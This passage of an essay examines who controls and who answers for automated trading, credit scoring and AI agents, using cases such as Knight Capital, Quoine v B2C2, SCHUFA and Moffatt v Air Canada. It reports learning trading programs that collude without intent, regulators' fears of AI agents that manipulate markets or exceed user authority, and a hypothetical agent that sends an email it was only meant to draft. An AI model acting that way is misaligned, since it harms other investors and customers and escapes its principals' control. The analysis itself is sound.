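Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw a large position building up in one account, but that account held positions from several sources, so they could not tell where the new ones came from. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The staff had little power to stop the harm because they did not know what to switch off.

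Knight answered for the event in two ways. It had to bear the losses on trades that nobody at the firm had chosen, and it paid a $12 million penalty. According to the SEC, this was the first case it brought under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, and requires them to:

- block orders that would exceed credit or capital limits set in advance;
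- block orders that are clearly erroneous in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates;
- keep written procedures and review every year whether the controls work;
- have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The broker must generally keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control rather than leave them to a customer. The rule makes control a legal duty, and the SEC penalised Knight for having too little of it, so it would be wrong to infer from the penalty that Knight was in control that morning.

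The penalty is better evidence that Knight could have had control. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. An automatic firm-wide limit of $100 million would also have helped. Knight built up its unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so it would have reached that limit in under a minute. The account where the positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders.

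The chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements beforehand. The chief executive had formal authority over the controls, but the signature did not show real authority over the router when the firm's reviews had never considered how it might fail.

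### The flash crash and Navinder Sarao

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). It recovered most of the loss the same day. In a joint investigation, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, traced the start of the crash to an investment firm's order to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index.

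An investor can start a sale like this with very little effort. According to the CFTC, a client picks an algorithm from a menu, chooses settings such as the time allowed and the largest share of trading volume, and clicks "OK". FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that the firm's algorithm aimed for 9% of trading volume and took no account of price or time. When other traders began passing the contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. The sale took about twenty minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same firm had taken more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

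The market was already fragile. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, reports in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the number of contracts traders were offering to buy fell from about 100,000 in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40, and then to about 1,000 within minutes. The price of the E-Mini fell by around 5% during that last drop.

FOW's figures allow a rough but-for test. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, while investors who wanted to hold them bought about 50,000. The firm made 35,000 of those sales. Without its order, and if nobody else had behaved differently, these investors would have bought slightly more than they sold. That assumption is doubtful, since other traders were reacting to the order, but the firm's choice of settings probably made a large difference.

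The firm also had some time to intervene. Its algorithm ran for nineteen minutes and kept selling after prices had started to recover. The exchange intervened first, automatically pausing E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Selling pressure then eased, and the price began to rise.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, had less influence on the crash than many people assumed. *The Flash Crash*, a study of exchange records, found that these firms did not cause it and traded much as they had on the three previous days. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, summarises later research as finding that they made the crash worse but did not trigger it. Many of the firms that stopped trading could have slowed the fall in share prices by buying, but they lacked the knowledge to do so with confidence. Berman reports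 that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Shares in Procter & Gamble, for example, were briefly down 36%.

In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them, a practice known as spoofing. The orders made it look as though many people wanted to sell, which pushed prices down. According to the authorities, his orders made up at least a fifth of the sell orders in the E-Mini market for part of 6 May.

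Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. Neither offence required proof that he had caused the crash, and his plea covered several years of trading. He had turned the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the market from exchange messages and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that he could not have foreseen such a result.

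Sarao fully controlled his own orders and was guilty of placing them deceptively, so his conviction matches his control over what he did. But the conviction is little evidence of who controlled the crash. The investment firm probably had more influence over the crash, but regulators brought no case against it over its sell order, which was careless but lawful.

The SEC responded with more automatic controls. Exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. These pauses reduce the damage from crashes that no single firm can predict, but they do not give anyone control over those crashes.

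### Quoine v B2C2

In April 2017, two customers of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, unknowingly bought ether at about 250 times the market price. In the resulting case, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal gave one of the most detailed rulings on whose knowledge matters when computers make contracts with each other.

Quoine also traded on its own exchange, where its program placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied with prices. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which then lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether. Someone had also disabled the warning message. The supply of orders dwindled over the next six days.

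On the night of 19 April, because there were few orders on the market, the exchange's software classed two customers as no longer able to cover their loans of ether. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which came from a program run by B2C2, another trading firm. Maxime Boonen, who designed the program, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for use when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, the customers paid 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

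Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and the court held Quoine liable for breach of contract because, under its terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine therefore answered for the reversal, the only step that a person chose after seeing the trades. Quoine also had the best chance of preventing the trades, because it had six days to notice the missing orders and could have built in a check on whether customers had enough money. It sold about 3,000 bitcoin for one customer who owned about 13.5. The customers had no chance to intervene because the system did not contact them before trading on their behalf.

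Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, one party's mistake about a term can void a contract if the other party actually knew of the mistake. Quoine could also ask the court to set the contract aside on grounds of fairness if B2C2 ought to have known of the mistake and had acted unconscionably. But B2C2's program had no knowledge in the legal sense, and no person at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened.

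The majority solved this by asking whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he set the fallback price that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. They also considered anything he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. They found that Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in strange conditions, and that he learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts.

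One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought the majority's test would require a programmer to foresee a particular accident or to know that every trade at the fallback price must be a mistake. He instead asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the actual trades and the state of the market. Boonen effectively answered that question the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

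The majority objected that the traders had chosen to let algorithms make their contracts without reserving a right to review the results. That is a fair point about how the traders divided the risk, but it also means they were bound because they had given up control over individual trades, not because they had exercised it.

The programmer rule works best for deterministic programs like B2C2's, which always produce the same output from the same input. A court could start from the price of 10 bitcoin, find the line of code that produced it, and ask Boonen why he had written it. The rule identifies the person who set the program's response, but that person may not know when it will occur. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at his price.

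A learning program may have no such line of code because, like Matthias's elevators, it learns its behaviour from experience. Asking what the programmer knew when he wrote the program reveals little about a strategy he never considered. The majority's rule could still apply to an operator who discovers that a program is exploiting other people's mistakes and leaves it running. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to apply to such a computer because it does not depend on the programmer's foresight, but it helps only when a trade looks obviously wrong to a person.

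### Traders that learn to collude

Some harmful trading would not look wrong to anyone. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs received private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much to trade. A large order earns more if the price stays still, but it also moves the price, which reveals the information. Traders can make more money collectively if they all hold back, although each can gain in the short term by trading more than the rest.

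The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table of estimated profits for each order size in each situation, defined by the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. After every round it updated one entry, using the profit it had just made and its estimate of the profits to follow. It mostly chose the order size with the highest estimate, but sometimes picked one at random, less often over time. The programs could not communicate and had no information about whom they were trading against.

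Dou and colleagues compared the programs' profits with what traders would earn if each did the best it could for itself in a single round, and with what they would earn if all acted together as a perfect cartel. For example, if traders would earn $100 each by competing and $120 each as a cartel, programs that earn $115 each have captured three-quarters of the possible gain from collusion. Across a wide range of market conditions and learning settings, the programs earned more than competitive profits, and they did so in two ways.

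In markets where prices carried a lot of information, the programs learned something like a threat. They traded cautiously after moderate price moves. After a large move, which usually meant that somebody had traded heavily, they all traded heavily for a while, which removed the benefit of abandoning caution. Economists had long known that human traders could sustain collusion this way. It works only when outsiders do little random trading and many investors do not react to short-term news.

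In other markets the programs colluded because they learned badly. For example, if heavy trading would earn a program $100 on average and cautious trading $80, a few unlucky rounds could lower its estimate for heavy trading to $70. The program would then switch to cautious trading and, because it now rarely experiments, might never find out that $70 was too low. If lucky rounds had instead raised the estimate to $130, the program would have kept trading heavily and corrected the error. Errors that discourage heavy trading therefore last longer than errors that encourage it. Dou and colleagues call this route to collusion "artificial stupidity" and the earlier route "artificial intelligence".

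The results come from simulations, so they do not prove that real trading firms' programs collude. The results are also not limited to such simple programs. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reviews research in which more modern learning methods also reached prices above the competitive level, in one case after much less training than Q-learning needs.

A firm that used such a program would control its deployment. It could choose another learning method or make the program trade more heavily, and it might have months to do so. But it would probably have no reason to investigate, because its staff would see healthy profits without knowing what the profits would have been under competition. Dou and colleagues could calculate that figure only because they had designed the market.

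American competition law might not make anyone answerable either. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and enforcers usually look for communication or shared intent. The programs neither communicated nor shared an intent. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there is no collusion without an agreement or intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but other investors would lose the same money whatever economists called the programs' behavior. If the law defines collusion as he does, it makes no one answerable for that harm.

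Other laws may cover more conduct. The EU's rules against market manipulation apply to some conduct because of its effect on prices, whether or not anyone intended that effect. But they are better suited to a trader who places misleading orders than to several traders who each hold back.

### Kill functions and named managers

European law tries to ensure that firms have control of their trading algorithms before anything goes wrong. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since 2018 and requires firms that use these algorithms to have effective systems and risk controls. Another regulation, RTS 6, specifies what these must include. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must limit the price, value and number of orders. It must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of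 a problem.

RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet led to a trade. Compliance staff must either be able to use it themselves or be in constant contact with someone who can. At Knight, a kill function and a clear instruction to use it could have ended the event much sooner. Neither would have undone the trades already made, and Quoine became liable because it tried to undo trades.

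When a firm reports a trade to its regulator, EU rules require it to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. The firm answers for the trade in either case, so the regulator can have a record that an algorithm made the decision and, separately, the name of the firm that is liable.

The UK kept versions of these rules when it left the EU, and adds personal responsibility through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Firms must set out which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. They must also certify each year that staff who approve trading algorithms, or check that the algorithms comply with the rules, are fit for the job.

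When an algorithm breaks the rules, a senior manager is liable only if the regulator shows that the firm committed a breach, that the manager was responsible for the area where it happened, and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Because of the last condition, the manager's liability depends more on control than the firm's does. But this is control over staff, budgets and procedures, and a manager who met the standard may still have had no influence over a particular trade.

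### AI agents that trade

Regulators have started to ask whether these arrangements will work for AI agents. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also thought the models might collude or manipulate markets without their human managers intending it or knowing about it.

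In December 2025 FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, listed similar concerns in its annual oversight report. AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority users meant to give them, or take so many steps that their results are hard to trace. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to involve a human, how to record what agents do, and how to restrict them. It presented these suggestions as considerations under its existing rules, not as new duties.

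The UK's Financial Conduct Authority likewise said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those on senior managers. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the regulator to explain how much assurance managers need about the AI systems they answer for. The request is sensible because a manager cannot take reasonable steps to control an agent without some idea of which steps would be enough.

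The firms that answer for trading algorithms are already largely the ones that control their deployment. They generally do not control individual trades, because they give up that control to trade faster. They have some power to stop an algorithm, but how much depends heavily on the rules. Rules that require limits that block orders, rapid alerts and kill functions give a firm a power to stop that it might not otherwise have built. Requiring a named manager or a signed certificate helps only if it leads someone to build and test those controls. Even good controls work only if a person or a machine can recognise the trouble. An unwanted $100 million position is easy to define in advance, but it is hard to define when a profit is too high because several programs have separately learned to hold back.

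## When a score decides a loan, who decides and who answers?

A lender, unlike a trading firm, usually has time to have a person review each decision before it takes effect. But by the time an application reaches a loan officer, other people have often almost entirely decided the outcome, and some of them work for companies the applicant has never heard of.

### One application

Suppose a self-employed gardener asks a lender for $8,000 to replace her van. Her application depends on five parties:

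1. **The data supplier.** Her phone company has told a credit bureau that she left a $60 bill unpaid. She had in fact paid it.
2. **The scoring company.** Its formula deducts 30 points for the unpaid bill, so she scores 604 instead of 634.
3. **The lender.** Its credit committee has set a cut-off of 620, and its software recommends refusing anyone below that.
4. **The loan officer.** She sees the application form, the score and the recommendation. She may approve the loan anyway if she writes a justification and gets a manager's signature. She lets the refusal stand.
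5. **The applicant.** She receives a letter with the officer's name on it.

The officer formally decides, but the outcome is almost fixed once the software compares the score of 604 with the cut-off of 620. Of the last 100 applications she handled, 64 scored at least 620, and she approved them all. She approved two of the 36 that scored less, so the cut-off settled 98 of the 100 cases.

Like the airline supervisor's override rate, that figure alone can't show how much control she has. The lender could find out by planting wrongly scored files in her queue, but an easier test is to check its existing records. Suppose she approved two of the twelve applicants who scored between 600 and 619, and all twelve who scored between 620 and 639. Applicants who score 615 and 625 are much alike, so if she had weighed each file herself, her approval rate would have risen gradually with the score. A sharp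 jump at 620 is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it suggests that she was following a score cutoff.

Four of the parties, each acting alone, could have changed the gardener's result, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. They differ in how many other applicants' results the same choice would have changed, and in what they knew about her. The table assumes that five of the 100 applicants were refused only because of how the formula treats small unpaid bills.

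| Party | A choice that would have got her the loan | Results changed, out of 100 | What the party knew about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | Reporting the bill correctly | 1 | That she had paid, if anyone checked |
| Scoring company | Deducting 10 points for small bills, not 30 | 5 | Her credit file, including the mistake |
| Credit committee | Setting the cut-off at 600 | 10 | Nothing |
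| Loan officer | Overriding the recommendation | 1 | Her form and her score |

The committee had the most influence over the results as a whole but knew nothing about the gardener. The phone company had the one fact that mattered but didn't know that a loan depended on it.

The gardener could have had the mistake corrected if she had known about it. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cites a federal finding that 5% of consumers had credit reports with errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. A credit file can also be misleading when every entry is true. According to the same report, payday lenders do not typically tell credit bureaus when a borrower repays, but unpaid payday loans often appear on file.

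### SCHUFA and the gap between two firms

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case involving a similar chain of firms. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also said that its partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

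The outcome of the case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

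In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score had a significant effect.

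The Court feared a gap in protection if only the lender's final act counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would not have decided anything. The lender might have to explain the score but generally could not, because it lacked the information. An applicant could then get no explanation from either firm.

The judgment moved answerability closer to control. SCHUFA had relied on formal authority, arguing that the lender decides because it signs the refusal. The Court looked at how heavily the lender's decision depended on the score, which is much closer to what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

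The match is still imperfect. The Court gave no figure for "strongly". A lender that follows the score in 98 of 100 cases would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that follows it in 75 would. The scoring company's position also depends on how lenders use the score, which it may not control. Suppose it sells the same score to two lenders, one of which refuses everyone below 620 while the other treats the score as a minor consideration. Producing the score is then a decision for the first lender's applicants and probably not for the second's, although the scoring company did the same work for both. The first lender chose to rely on the score and set the cutoff at 620.

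The judgment left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption applied. That court had doubts because the national law regulated the use of scores but not their production. The judgment also mainly concerns duties to explain and reconsider, so it does not by itself make SCHUFA compensate someone who was wrongly refused a loan.

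### What the scoring company must explain

A second case concerned what such an explanation must contain. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, even though the company had told her nothing more.

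The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what information an expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the customer needed. This included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its account was accurate.

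The CJEU, by contrast, requires the company to describe the "procedure and principles" it used so that people can understand which of their data it used, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The company does not have to hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

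The Court suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed with different data. The gardener would find this much more useful than a formula. If the scoring company told her that she would have scored 634 without the unpaid phone bill, she could find her receipt and have the entry removed, which would give her a little control over the next decision. But the scoring company could not tell her whether 634 was enough, because the lender had set the cut-off.

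### The right to a person

An applicant can get a good explanation and still have no way to reach anyone who can grant the loan. When the law allows an automated decision, the GDPR generally entitles people to human intervention by the firm that made the decision. If that firm is the scoring company, its employee could correct the gardener's score but could not lend her the $8,000.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers demand a clear explanation from the lender when it assesses their creditworthiness using automated processing of personal data. They can also give their own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a person also takes part in the assessment. Member states must apply the rules from 20 November 2026, so there is hardly any evidence yet of how well they work.

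Their effect on control will depend on what the reviewer can do. A reviewer who can look into the disputed phone bill and approve a loan below the cut-off has control over the act. If the reviewer can only confirm that 604 is less than 620, the gardener gets a reply from a person but the result stays the same.

### The American lender must give reasons

Under American law, the lender must explain a refusal, no matter who produced the score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, or how to find out. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explained how this duty applies to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023).

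The reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender may not tick the closest reason on a standard form if the real one is missing. If a lender used a complex model and refused someone because of their profession, the CFPB thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. A lender also cannot meet this duty merely by listing the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score.

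In an earlier circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty as other lenders. A lender that buys a model it cannot explain therefore takes a legal risk, and the model's supplier may have capped its own liability by contract. The CJEU made the scoring company answerable, while American law instead requires the lender to find out what it needs to know or use a different model.

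This duty tests for knowledge, which is one part of control, but not for whether anyone had that knowledge in time to affect the decision. A computer can work out the main reasons for a refusal and print them accurately in a letter without anyone having looked at the application or reviewed the decision. The letter must say which factors mattered, but it need not explain why.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty remains because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements and created no legal requirements. But borrowers have lost the agency's public commitment to reading the duty as the circulars did. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which campaigns for borrowers, published a guide to using the withdrawn documents in litigation (NCLC, 2025).

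### Who set the rules at Earnest

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change how it used AI (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court tested them. But the settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes in unusual detail how people's choices get into a lending model.

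According to the Attorney General, Earnest's first algorithmic model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. People chose the variables and their weights on the theory that these would predict default. One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default. The Attorney General alleged that using it was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Applicants could not change their college's rate, but Earnest could remove the variable from the model and did so in September 2017.

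Earnest also used "knockout rules" to refuse some applicants before any model assessed whether they could repay. Until June 2023, one such rule rejected every applicant who was neither a US citizen nor a green card holder. Like the gardener's cut-off, the rule let a few people decide many applications without reading them.

The loan staff at Earnest had more power than the gardener's loan officer. The company's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, ordinary underwriters could override the model on both approval and price, for instance by offering better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The Attorney General regarded this human control as a source of unfairness, alleging that similar applicants sometimes received different results and that underwriters had discussed their own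 biases in internal messages.

Earnest allegedly designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions. If so, the people who made those decisions continued to influence how new applicants were treated, but could no longer reconsider individual cases.

Some employees had to answer for refusals they did not understand. When Earnest's automatic system failed to produce a specific reason for a refusal, an employee had to work out the reason "without insight" into why the model had declined the application. Employees who rejected applications by hand chose reasons from a menu that sometimes left out factors the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. When the real reason was missing from the menu, they chose a different one.

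On this account, people at Earnest had plenty of control over deployment but did not know enough about its effects. The Attorney General alleged that the company had never tested its models for unequal effects. Company policy required staff to certify that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending policy, but the compliance officer never received a written certificate. The settlement requires annual tests, an inventory of every model and its settings, and a named person responsible for the knockout rules. If Earnest carries out these requirements properly, it will have more control than it had when it allegedly broke the law.

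### Who set the rules for the Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit twenty times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder described a similar experience. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that the bank Goldman Sachs was responsible for both the credit policy and the lending decisions. A customer who judged by the name on the card would have blamed Apple instead, and advertisements had presented the card as "created by Apple, not a bank".

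The Department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

Goldman Sachs could also identify the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained to the Department. The entrepreneur could not get an explanation from customer service, and the law required the bank to give reasons for a refusal but not for a low limit. New cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal. After the publicity, the bank abolished the wait and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands' within days. The bank had been able to revise individual decisions all along, but had not set itself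 up to do so when customers asked.

The inquiry thus found that the company had a great deal of control but no liability for discrimination, because it found no violation. It did not establish that the model had no unequal effects. Comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics cannot reveal whether past discrimination shaped those characteristics. The Department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality in this way. Goldman Sachs chose how much weight to give its applicants' credit histories, though it did not create them.

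### When liability shrinks and the model stays the same

The Department looked for both kinds of discrimination that American lending law has generally recognised. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy has unequal effects, and a lender that could not justify such a policy could be liable even if it did not intend those effects. Regulation B had referred to this "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

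On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the test and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, as it explains on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002*. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 21 July. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

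Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second lawsuit, which began in Massachusetts on 29 October. The rule remains in force while both cases proceed.

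Suppose a lender's model uses the default rate of each applicant's college. It approves 70% of white applicants and 58% of Black applicants. Without that variable, it would approve 66% of Black applicants with no increase in defaults. On 20 July 2026, Regulation B still supported a claim against the lender even if nobody there had intended the difference, but by 22 July it no longer did. The lender became less answerable, even though the model approved and refused the same people on both days and the same staff could have changed it.

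A defender of the rule could reply that humans are still in control, because lenders choose the model and the cut-off. This is correct, and it is a reason not to treat falling liability as evidence that machines have taken over. But a lender can then control an unequal result without being answerable for it, and the eight in every hundred Black applicants whom the model refuses for no gain in accuracy are no better off.

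The reply also assumes that the lender knows what the harmful variable does. Its staff can't remove the variable without knowing that, and to find out they have to compare results across groups. The threat of liability was one reason to pay for such tests. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the rule would affect the firms that lenders hire to look for violations. Two of these firms, BLDS and SolasAI, are suing in Washington. They have a commercial interest in the old rule, but their business also suggests that some lenders were paying for tests. Liability did not guarantee testing, however, as Earnest allegedly did none while the effects test was in force.

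Lenders are still answerable for intentional discrimination, and states can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest under its consumer protection act. Lenders must also still give refused applicants specific reasons. But an applicant cannot tell from her own letter that the same variable excluded other people like her. Punishing only intentional discrimination may even discourage lenders from looking for such patterns, because a lender that finds an unjustified gap and keeps using the variable is easier to accuse of wanting the result.

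## When a business uses an AI agent built by someone else, who controls what it does?

A lender receives a credit score as one number and knows in advance how it will use that number. A business that uses an AI agent knows much less in advance, because the agent may read files, send messages or spend money in an order that nobody planned. Another company has usually built the agent.

### One email, four contributions

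Suppose a customer complains to a furniture shop about a late sofa. An employee asks the shop's AI agent to deal with the complaint, expecting a draft reply. The agent writes the reply, copies in another customer's address by mistake, and sends it. This case is adapted from *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), which separates the contributions of the developer, deployer and user. The agent's own choices are a fourth contribution.

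- The developer shaped the agent's dispositions, such as how readily it asks for confirmation and how it reads a vague request.
- The shop, as deployer, connected the agent to its customer records and its outgoing email.
- The employee, as user, set the goal.
- The agent picked the steps, including which records to open and what to copy from them.

The "developer" may be several companies. One may train the model, another may build the application around it, and a third may install it at the shop. In this case, the company that built the application had set it to send replies without asking anyone.

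The application's builder, the shop and the employee could each have prevented the email by choosing differently, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. None of them knew enough to foresee the email. The employee did not know the agent could send anything, the shop did not know how the model chose what to quote, and the builder did not know about the sofa.

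The shop did have one kind of control that didn't require understanding the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, what it may infer, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the data. The shop could have let the agent read every order and still blocked it from sending email.

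This control weakens when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the shop's agent asks a courier company's agent to rebook the delivery, and the courier's agent asks a warehouse's agent to release the sofa. The shop chose only its own agent. The shop cannot switch off the warehouse's agent or limit what it may do, and may not know it exists.

Mistakes also accumulate along the chain. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, warn that later agents may treat an earlier fault as fact and act on it irreversibly before any person has reviewed the whole chain. If five agents work in sequence, each introduces an error 2% of the time, and none corrects the others, the chance of an error-free job is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. About one job in ten would go wrong even though each supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend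 keeping a record of every handoff. That would help an investigator trace the source of a wrong delivery address, but someone would have to read the record in time to stop the van from going there.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to Toronto. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt paid the full fare and then applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

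In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The tribunal wrote that the airline's argument amounted to saying the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case is famous for this supposed argument, and *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the tribunal's words to the airline. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and had not explained why. Taken literally, this would also have excused it from liability for wrong answers by its telephone staff.

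The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat. A customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had been negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

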